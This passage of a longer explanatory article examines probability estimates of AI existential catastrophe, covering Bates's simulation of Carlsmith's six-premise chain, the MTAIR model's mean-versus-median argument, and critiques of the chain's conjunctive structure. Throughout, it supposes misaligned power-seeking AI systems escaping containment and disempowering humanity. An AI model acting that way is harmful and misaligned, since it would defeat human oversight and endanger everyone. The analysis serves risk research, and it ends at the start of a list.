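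Each link also adds another chance of drawing a low probability. Suppose that one answer in ten to each question is below 10 percent. There is then a 47 percent chance that at least one of six random draws is that low, which would put the joint probability below 10 percent too. A high joint probability requires every link to be high. For six equal links to give a joint probability of 50 percent, each would have to be about 89 percent.

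This explains why low synthetic estimates outnumber high ones, and it holds for any long chain with widely spread, independent inputs. It doesn't show that the arithmetic mean falls, because a few very high estimates can balance many low ones, as in the earlier two-link example.

### What the 5,000 estimates look like

Bates generated 5,000 synthetic estimates from the full set of answers. If all 42 people answered all six questions, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations. The chance that all six numbers in an estimate come from the same person is about 1 in 130 million, so almost certainly every one of the 5,000 estimates mixes different people's opinions.

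| Way of getting a single figure | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average the answers to each link, then multiply (no simulation) | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the synthetic estimates | about 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the synthetic estimates | about 1.6% |

The headline figure is 1.6 percent. It is an approximation, because the author's computer would not take the 5,000th root that the formula calls for. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer without the enormous numbers.)

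Bates attributes the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent to uncertainty, but part of it comes from applying the geometric mean of odds at different stages. The 18.7 percent comes from averaging the estimates for each link and then multiplying the averages, while the 1.6 percent comes from multiplying first and then averaging the products.

The order of averaging and multiplying matters because the geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers near 0 or 100 percent. Some links in the survey drew many answers close to certainty, so averaging each link this way before multiplying tends to raise the product. Most of the joint probabilities are small, so averaging them the same way lowers the result. With arithmetic means for the six links, the product is about 9.7 percent, almost exactly the arithmetic mean of the simulation.

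The choice of average would have decided whether the essay qualified for a prize, because 1.6 percent is below the fund's 3 percent threshold, while 9.65 percent is above even the easier threshold of 7 percent. Bates thought the announcement left some doubt about which average the fund would bet on. Bates also did not want to emphasize 1.6 percent too much, because the essay was meant to get people to look at the whole distribution. Critics later objected to using the geometric mean to guide bets.

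About half of the synthetic estimates put the risk below 3 percent. Bates places roughly 38 percent of them in the lowest band of risk and another 13 percent between that band and 3 percent. The exact share in the lowest band is uncertain, because readers who discussed the essay quoted a figure of 33.2 percent for risks below 1 percent. About 5 percent of the estimates put the risk at 50 percent or higher.

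The distribution is uneven. Half of the estimates are below 3 percent, and together they contribute at most 1.5 percentage points to the arithmetic mean of 9.65 percent. The twentieth of estimates at 50 percent or above contribute at least 2.5 points.

Bates treats each synthetic estimate as a world we might live in and concludes that we probably live in one of the safer ones. The essay also makes the pessimist's point that if we found out we were not in a low-risk world, the danger would be much greater than we had thought. Based on the figures above, the average risk among the estimates over 3 percent must be between 17 and 20 percent, about twice the overall mean.

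The simulation only mixes the opinions of 42 people, so treating the estimates as worlds requires an extra inference. Bates acknowledges that, strictly, the headline result describes what "AI-interested rationalists" believe after a correction for the shape of the distribution. How well it reflects the real risk depends on how well this group forecasts AI.

### Checks on the result

Bates tried two other sets of inputs to see whether the pattern depended on the full survey. One used only the answers of the 14 self-described experts. Their estimates had the flattest distribution and the highest geometric mean, as expected from people who thought containment was more likely to fail. Even so, roughly 35 to 40 percent of the estimates were below 3 percent.

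The other set used the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted to fit the prize question. Bates set the probability that somebody invents AGI to 100 percent and multiplied the odds on every other link by 1.5, so a 40 percent probability (odds of 2 to 3) becomes 50 percent (even odds). These changes raise Carlsmith's own estimate from 5 percent to 15.2 percent, very close to the fund's 15. Bates acknowledges that the multiplier has no justification beyond producing that match. Again, around 35 to 40 percent of the estimates were below 3 percent, and the geometric mean was between those of the full survey and the experts.

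A risk below 3 percent is slightly more likely than not in the full survey of 42 respondents, but less likely than not in the sets from the experts and Carlsmith's reviewers. Those two sets therefore support a weaker version of the main claim. Bates committed to the full survey before seeing the results, which is a good reason to report it as the main analysis, but that doesn't make its respondents better judges than the other two groups.

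The essay also ran the original, unadjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and low-risk estimates were again much more common than high-risk ones. This helps answer the complaint that a badly worded survey produced the pattern. However, the numbers concern catastrophe by 2070 and include the chance that nobody builds the technology, which makes low results more likely.

Bates also tested whether the method would produce a skewed result from inputs with hardly any uncertainty. The test used 20 slightly different versions of each of Carlsmith's six point estimates, none moved by more than 1 percent. The synthetic estimates stayed close to Carlsmith's 5 percent. This was almost inevitable, because moving all six links by a full percentage point in the same direction changes the product only to about 4.6 or 5.7 percent. The test can catch errors in the spreadsheet, and it confirms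 that wide disagreement about the links causes the skew, but it can't show whether 42 people's disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty about AI.

### Shortening the chain

One worry is that an analyst could get any low figure by adding more uncertain steps. Bates gives the example of a step requiring that the universe has not ended in the meantime. To test whether Carlsmith's chain had too many steps, the essay reduced them from six to four by combining some that might belong together. For example, it merged permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe because someone might think that one inevitably brings the other.

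The shorter chain produced fewer extremely low estimates. The full chain sometimes gave probabilities as small as one in a million, which require several very low draws, and a chain with four links has fewer draws. The geometric mean hardly changed, and Bates took this as a sign that the result did not come from the exact division into steps.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the headline figure was almost bound to survive the test even if the steps were badly chosen. The essay's explanation implies that each new link is the product of one respondent's answers to the two old links. Suppose one person gives those links 20 and 90 percent and another gives them 80 and 50. Their products are 18 and 40 percent, which have a geometric mean of 27 percent. Taking the geometric mean of each old link first gives 40 and 67 percent, which also multiply to 27 percent. Grouping links this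 way never changes a geometric mean of probabilities. The essay averages odds instead, but odds and probabilities are almost the same when the probabilities are small.

A more demanding test would have asked people directly for the probability of each combined step, which might differ from the product of their earlier answers. The survey contains one such comparison. Respondents put the overall risk at 23.2 percent when asked directly, somewhat above the 18.7 percent from the pooled links. Among experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Bates considered these close enough to show that people answered consistently. The gaps might mean that people multiply badly in their heads, as the essay argues, or that they were thinking of routes to catastrophe that the six links leave out.

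### The limits Bates concedes

Bates describes the method as "incredibly brittle" when the links are correlated. In the essay's example, if whole-brain emulation turned out to be the best route to AGI, alignment might be easy because the system would already have human values. The probability of inventing AGI and the difficulty of aligning it would then depend on the same fact, so drawing them separately would produce combinations that make no sense. Bates tried to fix this by drawing from linked distributions, and concluded that the problem wasn't fatal but that solving it would take a better statistician.

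None of the checks deals with this problem, because all of them draw the links separately. They also all use some version of Carlsmith's chain. Bates said the results hold only under "quite specific structural assumptions" and hoped the MTAIR project would soon provide a better structure and more reliable numbers. The headline figure also rises considerably without the most extreme answers in the survey.

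The essay still treats a 1.6 percent risk as serious. Bates says that if donating bone marrow to save a stranger carried a 1.6 percent chance of death, that would be a reason to think very hard before agreeing. On this view, most safety work that was worth paying for before the analysis would still be worth paying for after it. The essay then advises funders on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

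The model is also limited to one AGI. Bates suspects that forecasters picture whichever system comes closest to causing a catastrophe, but points out that the model would be badly wrong if containing one system did not mean that people could contain the next. If people had a 90 percent chance of containing each of ten dangerous systems, and the outcomes were independent, the probability that at least one would escape would be 65 percent. The overall risk could therefore be high even if each system were unlikely to escape.

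## The case that uncertainty leaves the expected risk unchanged

In August 2023, Martin, Chrisman and Englander of the MTAIR project published *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which repeated a version of Bates's experiment and drew the opposite conclusion. They replaced Carlsmith's six numbers with distributions and multiplied them. As the distributions got wider, the median fell far below 5 percent, much as Bates had found, but the arithmetic mean hardly moved. They argued that the mean is the right measure of how likely a catastrophe is, so the lower median does not show that the risk is lower.

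### A working model of the chain

The article comes with a model of roughly 150 objects, built in Analytica, the program that holds the original MTAIR map. The model is much narrower than the map, which also covers topics such as the neocortex and the price of computation. It takes Carlsmith's chain unchanged, adds a way to represent disagreement among experts, and weighs the result against some general arguments from outside the chain. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?* describes this quantitative work as the project's second phase. Lonnie Chrisman, one of the three authors, is chief technology officer of Lumina, the company behind Analytica, so the article also demonstrates the company's product.

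The main evidence offered that models can settle arguments comes from a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had disagreed for decades. After they started working from a shared model, 20 of the 22 organisations backed the same plan, which California then made law. But the platforms already existed, and the parties could presumably check at least some of the model's inputs, whereas nobody can check the probability that humanity fails to contain a hostile AI.

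A user works through the model in a web browser:

1. Pick a date, such as 2070, and enter a probability for each of the six links.
2. Choose whose numbers to run: your own, Carlsmith's, those of any of his reviewers, or the reviewers' medians.
3. Choose how much meta-uncertainty to add. With none, the program just multiplies six point estimates.
4. With some, the program runs a Monte Carlo simulation and returns a distribution for the joint probability.

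Meta-uncertainty here means a distribution over probabilities, fitted to the spread of expert opinion. It is added to the ordinary uncertainty about whether each event will happen. Martin and colleagues thought it was necessary because experts on AI risk disagree so much. One might say 15 percent where another says 80, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists predicting rain.

### Fitting a curve to the reviewers' answers

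The experts are Carlsmith's reviewers. Carlsmith (2021) began publishing their comments that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He eventually listed twelve reviewers, then added reviews by superforecasters in October 2023. The reviewers' totals range from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The model's inputs are a few people's opinions, most of them several years old.

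The model fits a logit-normal distribution to the answers for each link. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50 percent has a logit of 0, 95 percent has a logit of about 2.9, and 5 percent has a logit of about −2.9. Probabilities stop at 0 and 100 percent, but logits can take any value, so they can be modeled with a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. Drawing logits from a normal distribution and converting each one back into a probability produces a logit-normal distribution.

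The model centres the normal distribution on the logit of whichever estimate the user has selected, which makes that estimate the median. It takes the width from the variation among the reviewers' logits. For a link with a median of 40 percent, a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale puts about two thirds of the draws between 20 and 64 percent. A standard deviation of 2 widens that range to between 8 and 83 percent.

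This fit is sensitive to extreme answers. On the third link, the difficulty of building safe systems, ten reviewers gave a usable number. Nine answers are between 15 and 80 percent, and Thorstad's is 0.1 percent. The standard deviation of the logits is about 2.5 with Thorstad's answer and about 1.1 without it. Around the same median of 57.5 percent, two thirds of the draws fall between 10 and 94 percent with that answer, and between 32 and 79 percent without it. Thorstad's confidence that the problem is easy therefore spreads the draws toward high probabilities as well as low ones.

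### What the model produces

Martin and colleagues report several results, and they come from different settings.

| Centre of the distributions | Width | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' answers | None | A median of 9.15% |
| The median of all the reviewers | The reviewers' spread | A 10% chance that the joint probability exceeds 17%, and a 5% chance that it exceeds 27% |
| The median of some selected reviewers | The reviewers' spread | A 50% chance that it is below 1%, and a 10% chance that it exceeds 15% |
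| Carlsmith's own numbers | Increasing from zero | The median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean stays almost level |

The second and third rows put a tenth of the distribution above different values, 17 and 15 percent, because the distributions have different centres. The article doesn't name the reviewers selected for the third row, so nobody can reproduce that result from the text alone.

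The article calls 9.15 percent the median among the reviewers, but half of the twelve reviewers put their own total at 2 percent or less, and the median of their totals is below 3 percent. The figure is probably the product of the reviewers' median answers to the six questions, which is roughly 9 percent. That product differs from the median total because hardly anyone gives the middle answer to every question. A reviewer who is close to the median on five questions and very low on the sixth ends up with a very low total.

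The authors describe the percentiles in the second and third rows as shares of experts, so that "about 5%" of experts think the risk exceeds 27 percent, but these are points on a fitted curve. Five percent of the twelve reviewers would be less than one person, and three of them (Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland) gave totals above 27 percent. The curve understates the share of high totals at least partly because the program draws each link's probability separately, while people who give a high probability for one link often give high probabilities for others too.

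The run with Carlsmith's numbers is the closest to Bates's argument. In this run, the authors applied the same width to all six links and increased it step by step. The median fell throughout, and eventually the 75th percentile fell too. Someone who looked only at these two measures would conclude that greater uncertainty means lower risk.

### Why the mean stays level

Martin and colleagues considered it absurd to conclude that ignorance makes a catastrophe less likely. Research that reduced our ignorance would then make a catastrophe more likely, even if the research found nothing alarming.

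Their answer rests on a rearranged definition. Write E[*x*] for the arithmetic mean of an uncertain quantity *x*. The covariance of *x* and *y* measures whether they tend to be high together:

cov(*x*, *y*) = E[*xy*] − E[*x*]E[*y*]

Moving one term to the other side gives the mean of the product:

E[*xy*] = E[*x*]E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

If the two quantities are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, regardless of how wide the distributions are. The same holds for a longer chain of independent links, because the product of the first two is independent of the third, the product of the first three is independent of the fourth, and so on.

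Suppose the probability of one link is equally likely to be 20 or 60 percent, and that of another, independently, is equally likely to be 50 or 80 percent. The second link averages 65 percent whatever the first one is, so the product averages 13 percent when the first is 20 percent and 39 percent when it is 60. The overall mean is 26 percent, the same as the product of the two links' averages, 40 and 65 percent. Moving the first link's values further apart, to 10 and 70 percent, lowers one of the two average products by as much as it raises the other, so the overall mean stays at 26 percent.

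As the distributions widen, the median falls even though the mean doesn't. Most of the products get smaller, and a minority get large enough to keep the mean where it was. The paper's claim that the median falls whatever shape the distributions have is too strong. If each link had a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, the median of the product would equal the product of the medians at any width. The median falls because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, whereas a lognormal distribution has no upper limit.

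The same rule holds in Bates's survey, where drawing from distributions did not lower the arithmetic mean. The two sides agree about the shape of the results and how to calculate each average, but disagree about what to report.

The argument depends on the links being independent. Martin and colleagues think the real covariances are probably not zero, but their model does not estimate them. The model therefore shows that spreading out separate estimates does not change the expected risk, but it does not show how large that risk would be if the links were correlated.

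### Why the mean still dips a little

The model's line for the mean isn't quite flat. Some of the waviness is noise from a limited number of random draws, but the line also slopes slightly downward because the model holds each link's median fixed as it widens the distribution. Under the identity, the mean of the product stays fixed if each link's *mean* does.

The paper attributes the slope to a slight decrease in the mean of the logit. That can't be right, because the paper also says that the centre of the normal distribution is held constant, and that centre is the mean of the logit. The mean of the converted probability changes instead. Widening a logit-normal distribution pulls its mean towards 50 percent, because there is more room on one side of the median than on the other. For example, a link at 95 percent can fall a long way but rise by only five points. The table shows how a standard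 deviation of 2 on the logit scale, a width chosen for illustration, affects Carlsmith's numbers.

| Link | Median, held fixed | Mean at this width |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 59% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 70% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 44% |
| 4. Damaging power-seeking | 65% | 59% |
| 5. Containment fails | 40% | 44% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 87% |
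| **Product** | **5.1%** | **4.1%** |

The mean probability falls for four links and rises for two, and the net effect is a lower expected risk. This result depends on Carlsmith's numbers. If an optimist put every link below 50 percent, all six means would rise, and the same procedure would raise the expected risk.

A loss of one percentage point out of five is not negligible, but it comes from treating Carlsmith's numbers as medians. Somebody who says "65 percent" might equally mean an average over everything they find plausible. If the means are held fixed instead, the expected risk no longer falls as uncertainty grows. The median risk falls either way, and the paper reports no visible difference between the two versions on its chart of percentiles.

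### Why the answer differs for aliens

Bates had borrowed the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, where accounting for uncertainty does change the answer. The Drake equation and the Carlsmith model both multiply uncertain factors, so Martin and colleagues had to explain why the same calculation would be informative for the Drake equation but misleading for the Carlsmith model. Chrisman had helped rebuild the Fermi calculation in Analytica for an earlier article.

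They reply that the two questions concern different parts of a distribution. The answer to "Are we alone?" depends on how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation, and this lower tail grows as the factors become more uncertain. "How likely is a catastrophe?" is answered by the mean of a distribution of probabilities, which does not change with the added uncertainty.

A toy example in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* shows that uncertainty can greatly change the probability of an outcome without changing the mean. The example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises around a star, in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If every factor is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star, the expected number of stars with intelligent life is 100, and the probability that the galaxy has no intelligent life is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor could instead be anything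 from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely, the simulated galaxy has no intelligent life 21.45 percent of the time. The expected number is still 100, because the mean of every factor is still 0.1.

The earlier Analytica article contains a similar comparison with less artificial numbers. In one version of the model in Lumina's *Where is everybody?*, life has about a 16 percent chance of starting on nearly every habitable planet and an 84 percent chance of starting on practically none. The mean is 8.9 million detectable civilisations, and the chance that we are alone is 84 percent. When the modellers instead assumed that life certainly starts on 16 percent of habitable planets, the mean was again 8.9 million, but the chance that we are alone fell to 17 percent.

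For AI, the inputs and the result of the corresponding calculation are both probabilities. In a variation on the coin toss that Bates took from *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a coin toss determines whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent or 19 percent. Before the toss, the chance of a catastrophe is half of 1 percent plus half of 19 percent, which is 10 percent. Anyone who has to estimate that chance without seeing the coin should still say 10 percent after it lands, even though the risk will then be either 1 percent or 19 percent.

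If the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is *N*, the chance that the galaxy is empty is about *e*⁻ᴺ, a curve that drops steeply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *N* grows. Averaging over uncertainty about *N* gives a very different answer from putting the average *N* into the formula. If *N* is equally likely to be almost 0 or about 200, the chance of an empty galaxy is close to a half, but putting in the average of about 100 gives a chance of almost zero. In the Carlsmith model, the chance of catastrophe is the product itself, with no such curve applied to it.

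The claim that uncertainty makes no difference to the expected risk holds for a single chain of independent links, which is what both Bates and the MTAIR researchers used. It can fail when a model includes several AGIs, and Bates had worried that the chain describes only one. In the earlier example, ten independent systems with a 10 percent chance each of escaping give a 65 percent chance of at least one escape. If the chance is instead either 0 percent for every system or 20 percent for every system, and we think both equally likely, the average per system is still 10 percent, but the chance of at least one escape falls to about 45 percent. In a model like that, uncertainty about a shared factor lowers the expected risk, as it does for aliens.

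Bates could accept all of this and still say that we probably live in a low-risk world, because the claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent is about the lower part of the distribution. But that claim makes sense only if "the risk" refers to something. In the coin example it does, since the coin has landed one way or the other. Martin and colleagues regard the six inputs as degrees of belief, which describe how much somebody knows about a question, rather than as quantities that could be measured in the world. On that reading, a spread of values around your own estimate mainly indicates how far new information might move you, and you can use its mean to make a decision.

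According to this argument, more uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous, instead of safer, if you describe survival rather than catastrophe as the outcome that needs several things to happen.

### Weighing the chain against general arguments

Apart from uncertainty about the six inputs, another reason to doubt their product is that the whole chain might be an unreliable kind of argument. Martin and colleagues mention readers who can find no specific flaw in such predictions but note that abstract arguments with many steps are often wrong in unexpected ways. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, seemed to show the same attitude in a tournament. They still disagreed with AI safety experts about the danger after discussing it with them, although the two groups agreed on many quantitative forecasts about AI itself.

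The model represents these doubts as "outside views", which are based on how similar claims or events have turned out, not on the steps that would lead to the event. Carlsmith takes an inside view, working through those steps. The paper discusses five outside-view comparisons.

| Comparison | Direction in which it points |
|---|---|
| A second intelligent species | Up. Human intelligence let us displace other animals, and a more intelligent AI might displace us |
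| Past arguments about existential risk | Down. Detailed predictions of catastrophe have not always been accurate |
| Claims that this is the most important century | Either way. Few centuries can be the most important, but today's rapid growth is also historically unusual and can't last |
| The record of futurism | Mostly down. Forecasters do badly without feedback, and arguments about AI rely heavily on abstract concepts |
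| Predictions about transformative technology | Down. Forecasters often overestimate how much a new technology will change |

The second row includes what the authors call sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a predicted disaster. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, so reading it as a forecast leaves out the response. The authors' example is the Cold War, when two deeply hostile powers avoided nuclear war.

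Users enter the credence in catastrophe, from 0 to 1, that they think the outside arguments imply. They also set a weight for the chain. The outside view always has a weight of 1, so a chain with a weight of 3 counts three times as much. Further weights divide the chain's share among the user and the individual reviewers, and the outside view's share among different arguments. The program then reports one figure for the chain, one for the outside view and one for the two combined.

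Suppose it combines them as a weighted average, as the weights suggest, and that the chain gives 5 percent and the outside view 1 percent. The result is 4 percent with weights of three to one in favour of the chain, and 3 percent with equal weights. If the outside view is instead 20 percent, perhaps because the user finds the second-species argument persuasive, the same change in weights raises the result from 8.75 to 12.5 percent. Giving more weight to outside views therefore does not always favour sceptics.

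The authors call this part of the model simplistic. Its weights are personal judgements with even less evidence behind them than the six links. It may also count the same doubt twice, since Carlsmith and his reviewers may already have adjusted their answers to allow for the poor record of such arguments, and nothing in the model would reveal this.

Fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, later discussed the model at a workshop and recommended weighting the chain and the outside view equally, which gave the outside view more influence than the model's default did. Two of their reasons were that financial markets had not reacted as if transformative AI were near, and that the arguments for danger, especially those about the difficulty of alignment, had received little broad scrutiny. Both reasons described the world in 2023, so the case for equal weights needs rechecking as markets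 and critics respond.

The fellows also found some of the six questions hard to answer as written. They took the third link to mean that at least one misaligned APS system exists. On that reading, more careful developers could also have built well-behaved systems, which might help defend against the dangerous one. To answer the fourth question, a forecaster must average over worlds with such defenders, worlds where earlier accidents prompted a strong response, and worlds where a single system improves too quickly for anyone to react. Two reviewers with the same expectations could give different numbers because they pictured different mixtures of these worlds. In the fitted distribution, that difference would appear as uncertainty about AI.

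Readers of the article also disagreed about whether it counted as a model of the catastrophe. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked for one, and a prediction market was taking bets on whether he would agree that one had been produced by October 2023. One commenter thought the chain qualified because it sets out causal steps, and because technical models could supply some of the probabilities and expert judgement could supply those for political questions, such as how governments would respond. Another replied that an economist would want to see the incentives of AI companies, regulators and thieves, and how they react to one another, and would regard a set of expert probabilities as a survey. The covariance identity doesn't resolve that objection, because it shows only that widening the distributions leaves the mean of the product unchanged, and that mean is only as good as the opinions used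 to set the middle of each distribution.

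## The case that a chain is the wrong structure

Bates and the MTAIR researchers disagree about which average to report, but both multiply the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain. Some critics think the chain itself is wrong. In the chain, catastrophe is an unusual event that requires six things to go wrong in turn, but these critics see it as the default outcome, which people will escape only if they get several things right. If they are right, the product is too low even before distributions replace the single estimates.

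An outcome is conjunctive if it needs every one of several things to happen, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Carlsmith's chain makes catastrophe conjunctive and survival disjunctive, because humanity survives if any of the six premises is false.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about AI, made this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Using the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix, he changed the probabilities of the premises from 65, 35 and 20 percent to 85, 95 and 95 percent, which raised their product from about 5 percent to 77 percent. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that AGI would arrive later than he expected.

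Soares thought some of this gap came from Carlsmith's method. People who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they put about 50 percent on each of *n* steps, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, and Soares worried that the estimate mostly reflected the number of steps.

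Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named this mistake the multiple stage fallacy. The usual example is an argument by the forecaster Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the presidential nomination into stages. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, quotes Yudkowsky's account of what goes wrong:

- People don't raise their later probabilities enough after supposing that the earlier steps have happened.
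- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed steps may not be necessary.
- They give middling probabilities to everything, so a long enough list makes any event look unlikely.

A made-up example shows how much failing to update can matter. Suppose we live in a dangerous world, where each of six steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, or a safe one, where each has a 10 percent chance, and we think both equally likely. Each step on its own has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent. But if the first step happens, we are probably in the dangerous world. The chance of the second step should then rise to 82 percent, and if the steps keep happening, the third should rise to 89 percent and the rest to about 90. Multiplying the first step's 50 percent by these updated chances gives the correct answer, 27 percent.

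A careful forecaster could update properly, avoid middling numbers and still use a chain. Only the overlooked routes are a fault in the structure.

Soares also tried the six-premise version and got 69 percent, eight points lower than with three premises. He took this as a sign that he had partly fallen for the fallacy himself. Carlsmith's two versions don't show the same pattern, though he had tried to keep them consistent.

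### How many steps the event really has

Carlsmith replied that some events do require several things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought an analyst should list as many steps as the event has, and that a catastrophe from AI has at least three: the technology arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to deal with it. If something like general incompetence makes several steps more likely, he would make it a separate premise.

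He accepted that the chain leaves out some routes. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or people might fail at alignment even though it was easy. But he doubted that such cases made up as much as half of the total risk.

If that is right, adding the missing routes would at most double Carlsmith's estimate, from 5 to 10 percent. Most of the gap between 5 and 77 percent must then come from the probabilities assigned to the links. Carlsmith said that he gave real weight to the optimistic answer on many questions where Soares was more than 90 percent sure of the pessimistic one, and that these differences added up.

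The containment link is a good example. Soares thought few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so he expected few warning shots. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got, as he believed they had with COVID-19. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reactions to the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island nuclear accidents. He could imagine research bans and intense international coordination if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. But he had some sympathy with Soares's point that few systems would fall between the two levels of damage, and was considering revising his fifth premise to link them more closely.

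MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a disjunctive argument that an AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans. The AI might have any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and MIRI argues that many of these would be enough on their own. A forecaster who required all of them would underestimate the danger. Outperforming humans is not the same as disempowering them, so the argument supports a high probability for the containment link but does not settle it.

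The dispute over stages has continued with newer numbers. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, multiplied five steps to reach a 2.6 percent risk of catastrophe from misalignment:

| Step towards catastrophe | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds artificial superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not align them | 30% |
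| More sophisticated methods do not align them either | 30% |
| Near misses do not lead people to shut them down | 40% |
| They are able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy but denied committing it, because each number was explicitly conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. The review added that people make the opposite mistake too, forgetting to multiply when an argument depends on many claims being true.

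Harms agreed that reasoning in stages sometimes helps, but thought this chain left out too much. For example, one hostile system might do enormous harm even if most others were aligned, or AI might gradually displace people without any sudden attack. He also objected to basing each step's probability on a general sense of uncertainty. If you split the next century into years and give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each, the risk over the century is 63 percent. The extra steps raise the risk here because each year is another chance to fail. The same problem arises in later models that repeat the danger over time.

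### Steps that may not be necessary

A reader of Bates's essay checked whether a catastrophe requires each premise in the chain. The reader judged the first premise necessary, since AGI can't cause a catastrophe if nobody can build it.

The reader expected people to build such systems even without the strong incentives assumed in the second premise, because the systems are scientifically interesting and might help to explain the human brain. The reader compared this to dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful and which, in the reader's view, scientists carry out without any strong incentive. If the hope of a grant or a permanent job counted as a strong incentive, almost any research would have one.

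The reader rejected the third premise for a similar reason. Even if some researchers find an easy way to build safe systems, others may try a different method, out of curiosity or because of a bad idea, and make a mistake.

The reader accepted that damaging power-seeking and the failure of containment together form a necessary step, but thought people could prevent it only in a very different world, where either a single AI dominated or society had become extremely resilient to attack. The reader also accepted that the last premise, that disempowerment is a catastrophe, was necessary, but thought a good outcome after disempowerment would itself require several things, including an AI with good values that could pass them on to its successors.

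Removing the second and third premises from Carlsmith's chain, while keeping his other numbers, raises the product from 5 to 16 percent. Removing the same two premises in Bates's survey raises the pooled estimate from 18.7 to about 26 percent. Both increases are probably too large, because the remaining estimates are conditional on strong incentives and difficult alignment. If safe systems were easy to build, a careless group might still release a dangerous one, but others would presumably have more safe systems to help contain it.

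Bates replied that a model should multiply probabilities when several things must all happen and add them when there are alternative routes to the outcome. Bates also thought that the reader had accepted roughly four of the steps, which would be enough for low estimates to outnumber high ones, much as they did in the shortened chain. That count seems too high, because the reader had combined two of the links into one step, and the arrival of AGI is a premise of the prize question, which removes another.

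### When survival needs several things

Carlsmith's appendix also restated the argument in terms of survival, partly because people may think it more sceptical to give any claim a low probability. Soares said this did not answer his objection. In the restated version, humanity still survives if any one premise is false, so six middling answers would give a 98 percent chance of survival. He wanted people to make another estimate from a list in which survival requires every item to be true, and then reconcile it with their estimate from the chain.

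In Soares's example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent. The chance of survival is then 22.5 percent, which leaves a risk of 77.5 percent. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.

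Michael Cohen's entry for the Future Fund's prize had a similar structure. Cohen argued that the risk was more than 35 percent, past the fund's first upper threshold, because people must solve several problems to avoid catastrophe. This kind of argument can reach 35 percent without much pessimism about any single problem. For example, if people have an 85 percent chance of solving each of three independent problems, the chance that at least one remains unsolved is 39 percent.

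Applying this reversal to a simulation of the earlier two-link example makes each link a condition that humanity must meet to survive. Each link's probability is still equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent.

| First condition | Second condition | Chance of survival | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 19% |

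The mean risk is 75 percent and the median is 91 percent, against 25 and 9 percent when catastrophe needed both links. Widening the distributions around 50 percent now has the opposite effect on the median:

| Possible values, equally likely | Median risk if catastrophe needs both | Median risk if survival needs both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 25% | 75% |
| 30% or 70% | 21% | 79% |
| 10% or 90% | 9% | 91% |

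The mean stays at 25 percent in the middle column and at 75 percent in the last. Anyone who treats each combination as a possible world, as Bates does, would conclude from the last row that we probably live in a high-risk world. Wide uncertainty therefore supports a low-risk world only if catastrophe is the outcome that needs several things to happen. The MTAIR researchers avoid this reversal because they prefer the mean, but the structure still matters to them because it determines whether the mean is 25 or 75 percent.

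The structure also makes a large difference with published numbers. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives three safeguards a 70, 70 and 60 percent chance of working, and any one of them is enough, so the chance that all three fail is 3.6 percent. If humanity needed all three, the same numbers would give a 71 percent chance that at least one failed. This swap isn't strictly valid, because the blogger estimated each safeguard's chance of working given that the earlier ones had failed. Still, it shows why critics want to settle whether a safeguard is sufficient or merely necessary before they discuss its probability.

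### A longer list of things that must go right

Soares went further under his username. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent and described what humanity would have to get right to avoid it. The requirements fall into three groups:

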